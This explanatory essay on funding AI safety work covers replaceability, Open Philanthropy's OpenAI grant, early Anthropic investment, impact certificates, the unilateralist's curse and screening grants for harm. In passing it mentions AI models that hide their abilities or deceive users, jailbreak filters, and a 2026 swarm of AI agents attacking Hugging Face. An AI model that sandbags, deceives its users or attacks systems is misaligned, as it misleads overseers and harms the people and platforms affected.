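Here π is the investor's profit, G is the gain to customers and outsiders, and L is their loss. For simplicity, π includes what the founders and employees earn. A venture fund maximises π. It cares about G only to the extent that somebody will pay for it, and about L only if a court or regulator makes the company pay.

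The amounts below are invented, in millions of dollars.

| Project | Profit (π) | Gains to others (G) | Losses to others (L) | Social value (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting software | 30 | 40 | 5 | 65 |
| Free test for dangerous AI models | −2 | 50 | 0 | 48 |
| Rushed AI product | 80 | 60 | 200 | −60 |

An investor would like the rushed AI product best and refuse to fund the test. A donor should choose the test, even though the accounting software has a higher social value, because investors will fund the software anyway, while the test will exist only if somebody accepts a $2 million loss. Donors can't outbid investors for the rushed product, but they can fund work on rules that would make its developer pay for the damage.

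Like Cybench, the test would protect people who didn't pay for it. They don't know that it would protect them, and each would prefer that someone else pay. A patent can sometimes turn part of G into profit, as it does for a new drug. But a discovery that a common training method is dangerous does the most good if every company hears about it at once, and selling it to one of them would leave the others uninformed.

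Venture investors also pass over many inventions that companies could sell. In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, Lerner and Nanda (2020) worry that only a "very narrow band of technological innovations" meets venture investors' requirements. A fund that has to return its investors' money in about ten years needs companies that can grow and find a buyer within that time. Lerner and Nanda also worry that a fairly small number of investors control much of the money for radical new technologies, and so influence which ones get built. They consider economists' ability to measure venture capital's effect on society still "nascent", so high returns are poor evidence that society would gain if donors copied venture investors.

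Most projects that investors turn down are bad, so a donor who hears that no investor wants a project should ask why. If the founder can't name anyone who would benefit, the donor should refuse too. If many people would benefit but none would pay, the donor has a good reason to give.

### If someone else would have paid

Unlike a venture investor's profit, a donor's counterfactual impact depends on what other funders would have done. People in the field call this replaceability. If r is the chance that another funder would have paid for the project equally well, the donor's expected impact is

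(1 − r)V + rF,

where V is the value of the project and F is the value of whatever the other funder does with the money it saves.

Suppose a well-known project needs $100,000 and would do $1 million worth of good, but has an 80% chance of being funded by someone else. The donor's direct impact is a fifth of the project's value, or $200,000. An obscure project that costs the same would do only $400,000 worth of good, but has just a 10% chance of finding another funder, so the donor's direct impact is $360,000.

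The obscure project is the better choice if the other funder would leave the saved money unspent. If the other funder would spend it on something worth $500,000, the well-known project has a total impact of $600,000 and the obscure one $410,000. A donor therefore needs to know how likely another funder is to pay and how good that funder's next-best grant would be. The formula also holds only if the replacement funding is equally good. Another funder might pay a year later or attach conditions that spoil the work, and preventing that also has value.

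Replaceability reduces responsibility for harm in the same way. If a rival would certainly have funded a dangerous project, refusing to fund it doesn't prevent it. People often use this argument to defend working for AI companies or investing in them, and it may be correct in a particular case. But if ten funders each assume that another would pay, all ten can feel blameless for a project that would have stopped if they had all refused.

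### When safety work speeds up AI

Safety work can itself cause some of the losses to outsiders. A method that makes an AI system follow its users' intentions lowers the risk that the system will pursue some other goal, but it also makes the system easier to sell, which brings in money to build a more powerful one. Similarly, a researcher who joins an AI company to work on safety may also end up making its models more capable.

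In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, described other ways alignment research could backfire. A promising method might draw people away from one that would have worked. It might also give companies a false sense of security, or help a malicious group control a powerful system. He thinks people trying to improve the very long-run future should put their chance of helping rather than harming barely above 50%. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the chance closer to 60% for effects over the next few decades.

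Estimates of how much people concerned about AI safety have sped up AI differ widely. Karnofsky believes progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his worries left AI companies and stopped improving AI systems, because plenty of other people want to win and would take over the investment and much of the talent. In *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one commenter guessed that people with effective altruist or similar motives had sped up AI by six months to three years by working at OpenAI alone, but added that this was higher than other people's guesses.

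The difference could decide whether their work did more good than harm. Suppose each extra month of preparation lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and these employees' safety work lowers it by one point. They do more good than harm if they bring dangerous AI forward by less than ten months. The commenter's range includes both outcomes, since a six-month speed-up would raise the chance of catastrophe by 0.6 points and a three-year speed-up would raise it by 3.6.

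Better data won't settle this question soon, because nobody can observe what other companies would have discovered without OpenAI. People also disagree about how much harm losing a month does. If dangerous AI arrives a month earlier, the safety field loses its last month of preparation, when it will probably be at its largest. But visible progress in AI also makes the field grow sooner. Many researchers and donors who became interested after ChatGPT might otherwise have done so years later.

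This matters very little for most grants. A study of how a government should respond to AI incidents, for example, won't help anyone build a larger model. It matters much more for research that AI companies would pay for, and most of all when the grantee is an AI company.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced that it had recommended $30 million ($10 million a year for three years) for OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), Karnofsky, its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with another board member. He planned to visit about once a week. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal.

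Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, and gave several reasons for wanting one:

- It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two leading organisations that were openly trying to build transformative AI, and thought safety research would need a place inside such organisations.
- If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that only worked on reducing risk.
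- Working closely with OpenAI would help Open Philanthropy understand the field and react to situations that it couldn't predict.
- OpenAI had other sources of money, so the grant wouldn't make up too much of its budget.

The last reason is awkward because the more money OpenAI could get elsewhere, the less difference the $30 million made. Open Philanthropy also wrote that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial even without the partnership. It didn't discuss in its published reasons whether the money might bring dangerous AI sooner.

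Open Philanthropy disclosed some close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Critics objected almost at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, said the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if the money wasn't important to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else from the deal, namely Open Philanthropy's public approval. Approval from a funder known for worrying about AI risk could attract staff who shared the worry.

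The grant was large for OpenAI at the time. Elon Musk, its main early funder, gave $38 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, another forum discussion, a commenter who had talked to Karnofsky and reread messages from the period thought OpenAI would have managed without the grant, most likely by raising its next money before 2019, or possibly by getting more from its first backers.

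Another commenter disagreed, because research at the frontier of AI is unpredictable and more money pays for more attempts. The commenter compared it to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, where each ball has a 1% chance of being a winner. Suppose OpenAI could have afforded 100 draws without the grant. The 30 extra draws from the grant would raise its chance of finding at least one winner from 63% to 73%. If it could already have afforded 1,000, the extra 30 would make practically no difference, because it would almost certainly have found a winner anyway.

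OpenAI's first backers had promised up to $1 billion, which would pay for the 1,000 draws. But if its main funder gave only $38 million, the first case is probably closer to what happened. A commenter who has served on another AI laboratory's board replied that investors don't wait for a winning ball, because an exciting story and smaller milestones are often enough to persuade them. This objection is fair, and it suggests that the grant gave OpenAI some extra time rather than saving it.

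As a member of OpenAI's board, Karnofsky encouraged its other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, according to the commenter who had talked to him. It is hard to show what any one director changed, though. He was still on the board when OpenAI announced in 2018 that Musk was leaving it. Karnofsky left in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year.

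By then OpenAI had created a for-profit company. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, more than 400 times the grant. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman returned and Toner lost her seat.

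Vinod Khosla, who calls himself OpenAI's first venture investor, wrote in The Information that the directors' belief in effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI, such as free doctors and tutors. In effect, he accused them of overlooking G in the equation. His firm's profit was also at stake, but that doesn't make those benefits any less real.

In 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose as well as shareholders. Elon Musk sued over the move away from the original nonprofit, but a judge dismissed his claims in 2026. The company was worth $852 billion at the time, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The early donors own none of the company, though the OpenAI Foundation's shares now back the large sums it may one day give away.

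One commenter in the first discussion called the grant quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, because influence over OpenAI was valuable and $30 million was cheap. Another argued that making the AI race 0.001% faster in exchange for making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would be an "amazingly good trade". An opponent thought a 0.1% speed-up might already outweigh that gain, but was so unsure that a decent argument could change their mind. Nobody in the exchange could say how to measure either percentage.

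Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, all else equal, but didn't accept that OpenAI had been a negative force. He thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and was probably more concerned about AI risk than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He also thought people should judge the grant separately from OpenAI, since much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions.

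For a while, supporters could cite OpenAI's promise, made in July 2023, to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment over four years. A commenter answered that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, 20% of the amount used in 2023 would equal about 0.06% of the amount used in 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the alignment work in May 2024.

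The events of 2023 are probably the best evidence about the seat. The safety-minded directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but not enough support from staff and investors to make the decision last. Better preparation might have changed the result, so the attempt doesn't prove that the seat was worthless. But Open Philanthropy had bought influence over a nonprofit of modest size, and that influence shrank as the company raised billions from people with other aims. A donor considering a similar deal should expect the same, and could ask for something harder to lose than a seat, such as a duty to publish safety tests before each release.

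### Early money in Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million that May, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Both had funded work on AI risk for years, and they were now buying shares in a company that planned to build the technology they worried about.

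These were very good investments. An early stake that later funding rounds had diluted to 0.1% of the company would have been worth about $1.1 billion at the listing price. Anything early investors give away adds to what the founders and employees have pledged.

The profit may never reach a charity, as happened with FTX. It put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022 and later went bankrupt. In 2024 its administrators sold the shares for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors, before their value rose enormously.

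The effect of an early investment by someone who plans to give the profit away is roughly

(1 − r)A + D.

A, which may be negative, is the difference the money made to the world by helping Anthropic. D is the good that the donated profit does, and r is again the chance that somebody else would have supplied the money. If r is close to one, the investor had little effect on Anthropic but still has the profit to donate. If r is low, the investor gets much of the credit or blame for A.

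Early investors can't take much credit for getting a safer AI company started if they also say that others would have funded it anyway. The first round was probably the hardest to replace, because Anthropic had no product and unusual aims. By the time it listed its shares, one more buyer made no noticeable difference.

D also has a downside, because the investor could have given the money away in 2021. If $1 million of shares grew to $200 million, an immediate grant would have had to do 200 times as much good per dollar as the later gifts to match them. A few early grants to new organisations might have done that much good, but an average grant probably wouldn't have. The comparison is also much easier now than in 2021, when Anthropic could have failed, as most young companies do.

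People disagree most about whether A is positive or negative. Critics say that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic encourages its rivals to hurry, which could cancel out some or all of the good from its safety research. Karnofsky replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that this would make sense if every company secretly wanted to slow down. He thinks many of them don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and that if Anthropic left the race, they would be glad of the better chance of winning and could recruit more easily.

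He sees three useful things only a frontier company can do. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to copy, test policies that a regulator might later require, and tell the world what the most powerful systems are capable of. One of his examples is a set of filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous answers.

Karnofsky's reply is stronger on whether rivals would stop than on how fast they would go. Companies that would never leave the race might still test a model for another month if they had one fewer strong competitor. When Wiblin asked about this, Karnofsky said AI progress would slow if Anthropic left, mostly because fewer people would be working on AI. That may be true, but he offered no evidence about competitive pressure. He also has an enormous financial interest in the answer, since his wife is Anthropic's president. He acknowledges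 that nobody could see him as independent.

Neither side has measured the pressure. A useful test would check whether rivals shortened their safety testing after Anthropic's major releases, and whether they adopted its safety methods when they might not have developed their own. Shorter testing would count against the early investors, and adoption of the methods would count in their favour.

Anthropic shares also give their owners a conflict of interest as donors. Suppose a group asks for $300,000 to campaign for a law that would delay Anthropic's next model. If the law would lower the share price by 1%, a donor with $1 billion of shares would lose $10 million. The donor may well support the group anyway, but the group can't be sure and might choose a gentler campaign. Donors could reduce the problem by selling their shares early, or by letting someone who owns none decide on grants that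 affect Anthropic.

### Safety companies with paying customers

Some investors look for companies that can both make AI safer and earn a profit. They include Halcyon Ventures, Juniper Ventures, Lionheart Ventures and Tallinn's investment company, Metaplanet. Juniper was an early backer of Goodfire, which works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. In April 2025 Goodfire raised $50 million in a round that Menlo Ventures led and Anthropic joined. Few AI safety nonprofits could raise that much so early, and little of the money would otherwise have gone to grants.

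Customers also provide feedback, which is one reason Manifund's incubator prefers companies to nonprofits. Chen, who is organising it, thinks even nonprofits can learn from charging. He approved when the Effective Altruism Global conferences began selling tickets, since buying a ticket at least shows that visitors get some value from attending. He also thinks it is healthier for organisations to pay each other a fair price than to give everything away.

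Sales measure the value to customers, however, and safety companies exist largely to benefit other people. Goodfire's methods could help detect whether a model is deceiving its users, but they could also help a customer make a model more accurate or extract scientific knowledge from it. The Arc Institute, a research organisation and one of Goodfire's first partners, used the methods to study a model trained on DNA. This work is valuable, but demand for it doesn't show whether the same methods would catch a deceptive model.

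Suppose a safety startup has enough engineers for one new product. A tool that stops chatbots from embarrassing their owners would bring in $3 million and do another $1 million worth of good for the public. A test for signs that a model is hiding its abilities would bring in $500,000 and do $20 million worth of good. The test is worth more than five times as much in total, but a founder who has to raise money again next year will probably build the chatbot tool. The founder may not notice the conflict, because satisfied customers will keep saying the product makes them feel safer.

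Investigating an AI company raises a harder problem, because the customer may dislike the result. After a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient helped start and still funds (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The Next Web reports that Coefficient had given Redwood about $36.6 million, and that Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two researchers from METR, which tests AI models.

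A company that depended on OpenAI for its revenue would have had a reason to go easy on it. Redwood didn't have that reason, but donors have interests too. Coefficient's main donor was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, so OpenAI might object to a harsh report even if the investment had no influence on the investigation. Such investigators would be more independent if their money came from several donors, or from a common fund that all AI companies had to pay into.

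Donors can also invest in safety companies. If ordinary investors expect to make money from a company, they will usually fund it, and a donor who buys the same shares adds little. The better opportunities are companies that lose a little money for their investors but do a lot of good for outsiders. Suppose a company needs $5 million and will pay back $4 million on average. Ordinary investors will refuse. A donor who invests loses $1 million on average and can expect to spend the other $4 million again, whereas a $5 million grant would be gone.

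The donor has to be honest about that $4 million, because an optimistic forecast can make a poor investment look like a cheap grant. The company may also raise money later from investors who want it to drop the work that loses money. Lerner and Nanda worry that venture firms have become less strict in overseeing companies, and a donor with a small stake will have even less control. Paying separately for the work that the public needs is safer. For example, a donor could buy shares in a company that sells security tools and also give it a grant to publish its tests for dangerous models, paid only after the tests are public.

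## Grants that can do more harm than their cost

Limited liability protects a donor who buys shares in a safety company, but not the people the company harms. If a chemical company poisons a river and goes bankrupt, the shareholders lose their stakes and the neighbours can claim only what the company has left.

A funder rarely has to pay for damage its grantees do, but it still has to count that damage as part of the grant's result. People in the field sometimes call this downside "unbounded", meaning that the harm can be very large compared with the grant. A $50,000 campaign that delayed a useful safety law by a year might do $5 million in damage, or 100 times its cost.

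### A portfolio of bad bets

Suppose a project costs 1. It has a 10% chance of doing 100 worth of good, a 10% chance of doing 200 worth of harm, and an 80% chance of achieving nothing. An investor who collects the gains and ignores the harm expects to make

0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9.

The expected value for the world is

0.1 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 − 1 = −11.

Funding more of these projects makes the investor safer and the world worse off. The table assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently.

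| Number of projects | Expected value for the world | Chance that the investor makes money | Chance that the world gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −11 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | −110 | 65% | 27% |
| 100 | −1,100 | Over 99.9% | 5% |
| 1,000 | −11,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

Ten projects have a better chance of a positive total than one, because a single project usually just wastes the money spent on it, while ten might include a success and no disaster. As the portfolio grows, a success without a disaster becomes very unlikely, and the average result per project settles near −11. Venture investors hold many companies to make sure they own a few big successes, but a large portfolio of projects like these is also sure to include disasters.

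The project would be worth funding if its chance of disaster were below 4.5% instead of 10%. Few grantmakers could tell those two risks apart by reading a proposal.

### Anti-unicorns

Investors call a private startup worth more than $1 billion a unicorn. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that investors look for unicorns and don't have to worry about "anti-unicorns". A failed startup's value usually can't fall far below zero. But a project that tries to influence the long-run future can do harm many orders of magnitude larger than its budget, even if the team and its funder are small.

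Kulveit thought the most harmful projects might be the ones that succeed by their own standards, where a competent team meets its goals and changes the world in a direction that is wrong in some way nobody noticed. Funders therefore can't rely only on judging whether a team can carry out its plan, because a better team does more damage with a bad plan. This is a serious problem for the practice in venture capital of backing people and letting them work out what to do.

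A reader of *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* made the same objection to comparing good opportunities with gold deposits. A prospector who digs in the wrong place just finds no gold, whereas a bad grant can leave things worse than before.

Startups can also do serious harm, by injuring customers and bystanders or by drawing people and money away from more useful work. Kulveit's contrast therefore applies more to the investor's finances than to the effects on society.

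AI safety projects can do harm in several ways:

- **Dangerous information.** A report that warns the public about a possible weapon can also give someone the idea of building it.
- **Bad publicity.** A careless campaign can make politicians or journalists distrust everyone who works on the problem.
- **Faster AI development.** Safety research can make AI systems more capable or easier to sell.
- **False reassurance.** Kulveit's example is an official "AI safety certification" introduced before anyone knows how to tell whether a system is safe.
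- **A damaged field.** Weak but visible research can put off good students, and quarrels between organisations can make people stop cooperating.

80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* describes other, less visible harms. A project can hire people who would have done more good elsewhere. It can also announce that it will solve a problem, which discourages others from trying, and then never get going.

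80,000 Hours considers these risks worst in "fragile fields", which have no settled reputation, little agreement among experts, few clear signs of whether the work is succeeding, and opponents who could exploit a mistake. The charity regards global health as fairly safe by comparison, and thinks AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest work it recommends. AI safety is much larger than when the article first appeared in 2018, so one mediocre paper probably does less damage to the field's reputation now, but a political mistake could do more because governments are paying attention.

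### Known cases

Few cases of serious harm are public. The standard example is Scared Straight, a program that took teenagers to meet prisoners in the hope of frightening them away from crime. Evaluations found that it increased crime. Researchers discovered this by comparing teenagers who took part with similar ones who didn't, a comparison that hardly any AI safety project allows.

The collapse of FTX is the best-known case close to the field, though the damage came from a donor's fraud rather than a badly chosen grant. 80,000 Hours calls the collapse a huge setback for the reputation of every cause that Sam Bankman-Fried had claimed to support.

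80,000 Hours also describes a mistake of its own, its early promotion of "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate). It did this partly because the idea attracted easy publicity, and wasn't confident that it was the best advice. Years later, despite several corrections, many people still thought earning to give was the charity's main recommendation. It is hard to say how much harm this did.

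When someone asked Kulveit's readers for examples, one named Intentional Insights, an outreach organisation that people within effective altruism had criticised publicly and at length. The person who asked thought the community had handled it well and that it had done almost no damage. The reply was that senior people had probably spent several weeks of work on the problem. That is a real loss, but it is much closer to an ordinary failed grant than to an anti-unicorn.

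Funders know of more cases than they publish. Kulveit could probably have listed about ten projects or actions with large risks, but he expected a public list to cause controversy without helping much. Many people also dislike criticising well-meaning projects in public, and describing a leak of dangerous information can spread the information further.

As a result, nobody outside a few funders can estimate how often grants do serious harm. None of the public cases above is an AI safety grant that clearly did damage worth 200 times its cost. The OpenAI grant might be one if its harshest critics are right, but that depends on how much it sped up AI, which is unresolved. The numbers in the example therefore show how harm changes a decision, but they can't be used to estimate how common harm is.

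### When nobody has to think the project is good

Impact certificates let investors profit if a later funder buys the credit for a successful project. They can make harmful projects attractive because their price can't fall below zero. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, 2022) points out that the certificates of a disastrous project are worth the same as those of a harmless failure.

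In the example, a certificate that pays 100 with a 10% probability is worth 10 on average. An investor would pay the project's cost of 1 for it, even if every investor knew that the project was worth −11 to the world. Denis Drescher, who was building a market for certificates, called this the "distribution mismatch", because investors' profits and the project's effects have different probability distributions.

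Sceptics can't correct the price by betting against the certificate. If the certificate has a 10% chance of being worth $1 million and will otherwise be worth nothing, its fair price is $100,000. Someone who sells it short for less will lose money on average, however terrible the other outcomes are.

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also worried about the later funders who buy the certificates. Careful buyers don't help much if a careless one is willing to pay more. A buyer judging a reckless project that turned out well may also conclude that it was never very reckless.

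Several readers replied that ordinary companies pose the same problem, since their investors also keep the gains and avoid most of the losses. Investors were once fully liable, but lawmakers limited their liability because too few people would start businesses if they risked losing everything they owned. One reader thought it unfair to require special safeguards in certificate markets, whose final buyers at least want to do good.

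Companies get feedback on what they do. A company grows if customers like its work and shrinks if they don't, and people it injures can sue. A project that publishes dangerous information can do all of its harm in a day, with no identifiable victim who could sue. Projects that get money only because the certificate market exists are also an unusual group, because every ordinary funder has either missed them or turned them down.

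The discussion produced four main proposals, and the example shows what each would involve.

| Proposal | In the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers never pay more than the project seemed worth at the start | The certificate is worth nothing, because the project was worth −11 | Every buyer has to follow the rule and resist hindsight |
| Founders or investors put down a deposit, which they lose if the project does harm | The deposit has to be at least 90 to remove the expected profit of 9 | Few small projects could find 90 times their cost |
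| Founders buy insurance that pays for any harm | A fair premium is 20, which turns the investor's 9 into the true −11 | No insurer could pay for a global catastrophe |
| The people running the market remove risky projects | The certificate never goes on sale | They have to do the vetting that the market was supposed to replace |

Insurance is the most elegant of these, because it makes the investor's expected profit equal the project's value to the world. But it works only when an insurer can measure the harm and afford to pay for it, and an insurer could do neither for the projects people fear most.

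Drescher's team replied that it could delete any certificate on its site and was willing to. It preferred finished pieces of writing, such as papers, to open-ended projects like starting an organisation. It also noted that prize contests, which reward success without punishing harm, had run for a long time without routinely causing catastrophes. These points are reassuring about small, well-run markets, but Ofer and Cotton-Barratt mainly feared large markets that nobody controlled. So little money has gone into certificates that this fear remains untested.

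The same mismatch can arise whenever a funder pays only for success. When a Survival and Flourishing Fund panel turns down a project that a speculator backed, the speculator loses the same amount whether the project achieved nothing or did a lot of damage. The fund could fix this fairly easily by taking away the budget of any speculator who ignores an obvious danger.

### The unilateralist's curse

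An ordinary grant needs only one funder who believes the project is good, so one mistaken funder is enough to get a harmful project funded. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a harmful project becomes more likely to go ahead as more people gain the power to start it, even if all of them are careful and unselfish.

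Suppose N funders consider the same harmful project independently, and each has a probability p of mistakenly approving it. The chance that one funder correctly refuses is 1 − p, and the chance that all N refuse is (1 − p)^N. The chance that somebody funds it is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each funder independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly funding a harmful project, the chance that at least one of ten funders does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With 20 funders it is about 88%. To keep the project's chance of getting money at 10% with ten funders, each would have to make the mistake only about 1% of the time.

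These mistakes can happen even when no one is biased towards action. In the model, each person's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too low as too high. The average estimate may be accurate, but the most optimistic person makes the decision for everyone. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, four people are enough to make the chance of a mistake about 50%.

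The paper's historical examples include the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it, but in 1859 a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting. He reportedly thought that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The danger is smaller than the formula implies if funders make the same mistakes. If all ten follow the same expert's advice, the chance that somebody funds the project is still 10%. AI safety funders share many friends and assumptions, so they probably suffer less from the curse than ten strangers would.

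### What a refusal tells the next funder

Stein-Perlman (2026) explains in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* that if other funders could have paid for a project, a new funder makes a difference only when all of them have declined, and they may have declined because they know something the new funder doesn't.

Suppose half of all projects are good and half are harmful, and each funder approves 60% of the good ones and 10% of the harmful ones. A funder that approves a project can be about 86% sure it is good. If the funder then learns that two others independently rejected the project, the probability falls to 54%, or to 35% if three did.

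A new donor who starts with projects Coefficient turned down should therefore ask why, since a refusal for lack of time is little evidence against a project. Stein-Perlman recommends checking with the grantmakers who might know more, but acknowledges that they may have to keep part of the answer secret.

Donors don't always check with other funders before paying for a project. A grantmaker for the Long-Term Future Fund reported that several donors had paid for projects because they were confident the fund would support them and thought they could move faster. The fund had already rejected some of those projects. In other cases, it had found evidence of plagiarism, faked data or broken agreements when checking applicants. It usually kept its reasons for rejecting applicants private, because a public explanation could embarrass the applicant, reveal confidential information or lead other funders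 to copy a judgement that might be wrong.

### Three remedies and the opposite mistake

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation become less willing to act alone, and suggest three ways to do it.

They can start by sharing what they know and discussing it. But this takes time, and they may not know about each other or may be trying to avoid sharing dangerous information. They may also still disagree afterward.

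Someone who can't consult the others can demand a larger expected benefit before acting. Each person should imagine being the most optimistic member of the group and ask how good the project would be in that case. In one version of the model, where both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the only person able to act should go ahead if the estimated value is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 when two people could each act, and to 1 when four could.

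The last remedy is to let the group decide, perhaps by a vote, even if some members still think the decision is wrong. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers. They met at Asilomar in California the next year and agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

A vote can easily make a group too cautious. The United Nations Security Council is the extreme case, because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If each of ten funders has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, and one objection is enough to stop it, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will block it.

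The table shows what happens between the extremes, assuming that ten funders judge independently and that each approves a harmful project 10% of the time and an unusual but good one 30% of the time. The last column adds the two projects' average results under each rule, counting the good project as worth 100 and the harmful one as −200.

| Approvals needed out of ten | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead | Average total value |
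|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 97% | −33 |
| 2 | 26% | 85% | +32 |
| 3 | 7% | 62% | +48 |
| 6 | 0.01% | 5% | +5 |
| 10 | Almost never | Almost never | About 0 |

A majority vote prevents nearly all of the harm here, but also nearly all of the good. Requiring three approvals works best, and requiring just two removes more than half of the risk. These results depend on the size of the harm and assume ten equal funders, which AI safety doesn't have. Still, a donor who wants to fund something risky should probably look for one or two independent people who agree, rather than wait for everyone.

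*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to asking people to conform at all. It lists people who did great good by acting against the views around them, including Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. It also argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, from friends, employers and the law, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should have to name a specific harm.

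Bostrom and colleagues had conceded part of this. They accept that a rule of conformity might have done more harm than good in the past, and that it would probably have ruled out Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of America's war in Vietnam. But they note that successful rebels may be better remembered than failed ones, and they think the balance may have changed in science, which now rewards originality much more than it did before the Enlightenment.

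Most of the heroes in these examples also faced opponents with different values. The curse applies to people who share a goal but disagree about whether a project will achieve it, which describes AI safety funders better than it describes Tubman and slaveholders. Asking for a specific harm is still reasonable, because a funder can investigate one but can do little with a vague feeling of danger.

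### How to screen for harm

Before approving a grant, the funder can write down the worst plausible result and how it would come about. The funder should also estimate roughly how likely that result is, because an imaginative reviewer can invent a catastrophe for almost any project, and ask whether anyone could undo the damage. A researcher can correct a mistaken paper, but a badly designed media campaign may be harder to undo because it may be the first thing millions of people hear about AI safety.

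80,000 Hours advises people to drop any option that might do great harm if they have a safer one, partly because estimates of large benefits and large costs are unreliable. It admits that the options with the largest benefits often have the largest risks too. In those cases, the funder may be able to change the project. For example, a team could show a sensitive report to a few officials before deciding whether to publish it.

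A written review catches only the dangers the reviewer can imagine. A grantmaker with a technical background may miss a political risk, so the next step is to ask other people.

80,000 Hours suggests showing the plan to informed people and stopping if a significant minority expect it to do serious harm. It distinguishes this concern from doubts that the project will achieve much, which are a poor reason to stop somebody else from trying.

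A rule like this can work well. Suppose a funder asks ten people, each of whom spots a harmful project half the time and wrongly objects to a good one 10% of the time. If the funder stops a project when at least three people object, it stops about 95% of harmful projects and only 7% of good ones. If one objection is enough, it stops almost every harmful project but also 65% of good ones.

The ten people have to answer separately, or the funder may count one opinion several times. Consultation also shouldn't become a second application to Coefficient, so funders can ask its staff whether a project might be dangerous without asking whether Coefficient would have funded it.

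Funders could apply stricter checks only to risky categories of grants, since checking every application carefully would take far too much time. If the field received 1,000 applications and spent the venture investors' 118 hours on each, it would need about 90 grantmakers working only on these checks, well above Hazell's estimate of how many work full time. Checking only the riskiest 100 applications this carefully would take about nine grantmakers.

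The riskier group should probably include political campaigns, outreach to large audiences, research on dangerous capabilities, and work that could help AI companies build stronger models. It should also include large grants that give one person a lot of power. Stein-Perlman warns against plans that depend on empowering somebody untrustworthy and hoping for the best. Six months of salary for a student to work on a mathematical problem belongs in the other group, where the funder can decide quickly and accept some waste.

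Some harmful projects will look safe and escape the stricter checks. A funder can reduce this problem by letting any staff member move an application into the riskier group. The funder also has to reassess projects that change, since a small research project can turn into a public campaign within a year.

A refusal may not stop the project, because the applicant can go to another funder or carry on without money. A funder that sees a real danger should tell the applicant about it and, if possible, offer a conversation with someone who could help make the plan safer. This takes more time than a standard rejection, but only a few applications should need it.

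### When caution does the damage

The fear of doing harm has also prevented good projects. Kulveit, who warned about anti-unicorns, later wrote that people had turned such warnings into a crude rule against starting anything, which he thought was wrong and had lost some real value. 80,000 Hours had a similar worry about its own advice, because it expected that the people who took it most seriously would be those who were already too cautious.

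A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund described an application that looked promising, though a few things in the applicant's history seemed slightly worrying. While the grantmaker was investigating, another funder paid for the project, apparently without the same checks. None of the worries came true, and the grantmaker later used the case to illustrate the drawbacks of excessive caution.

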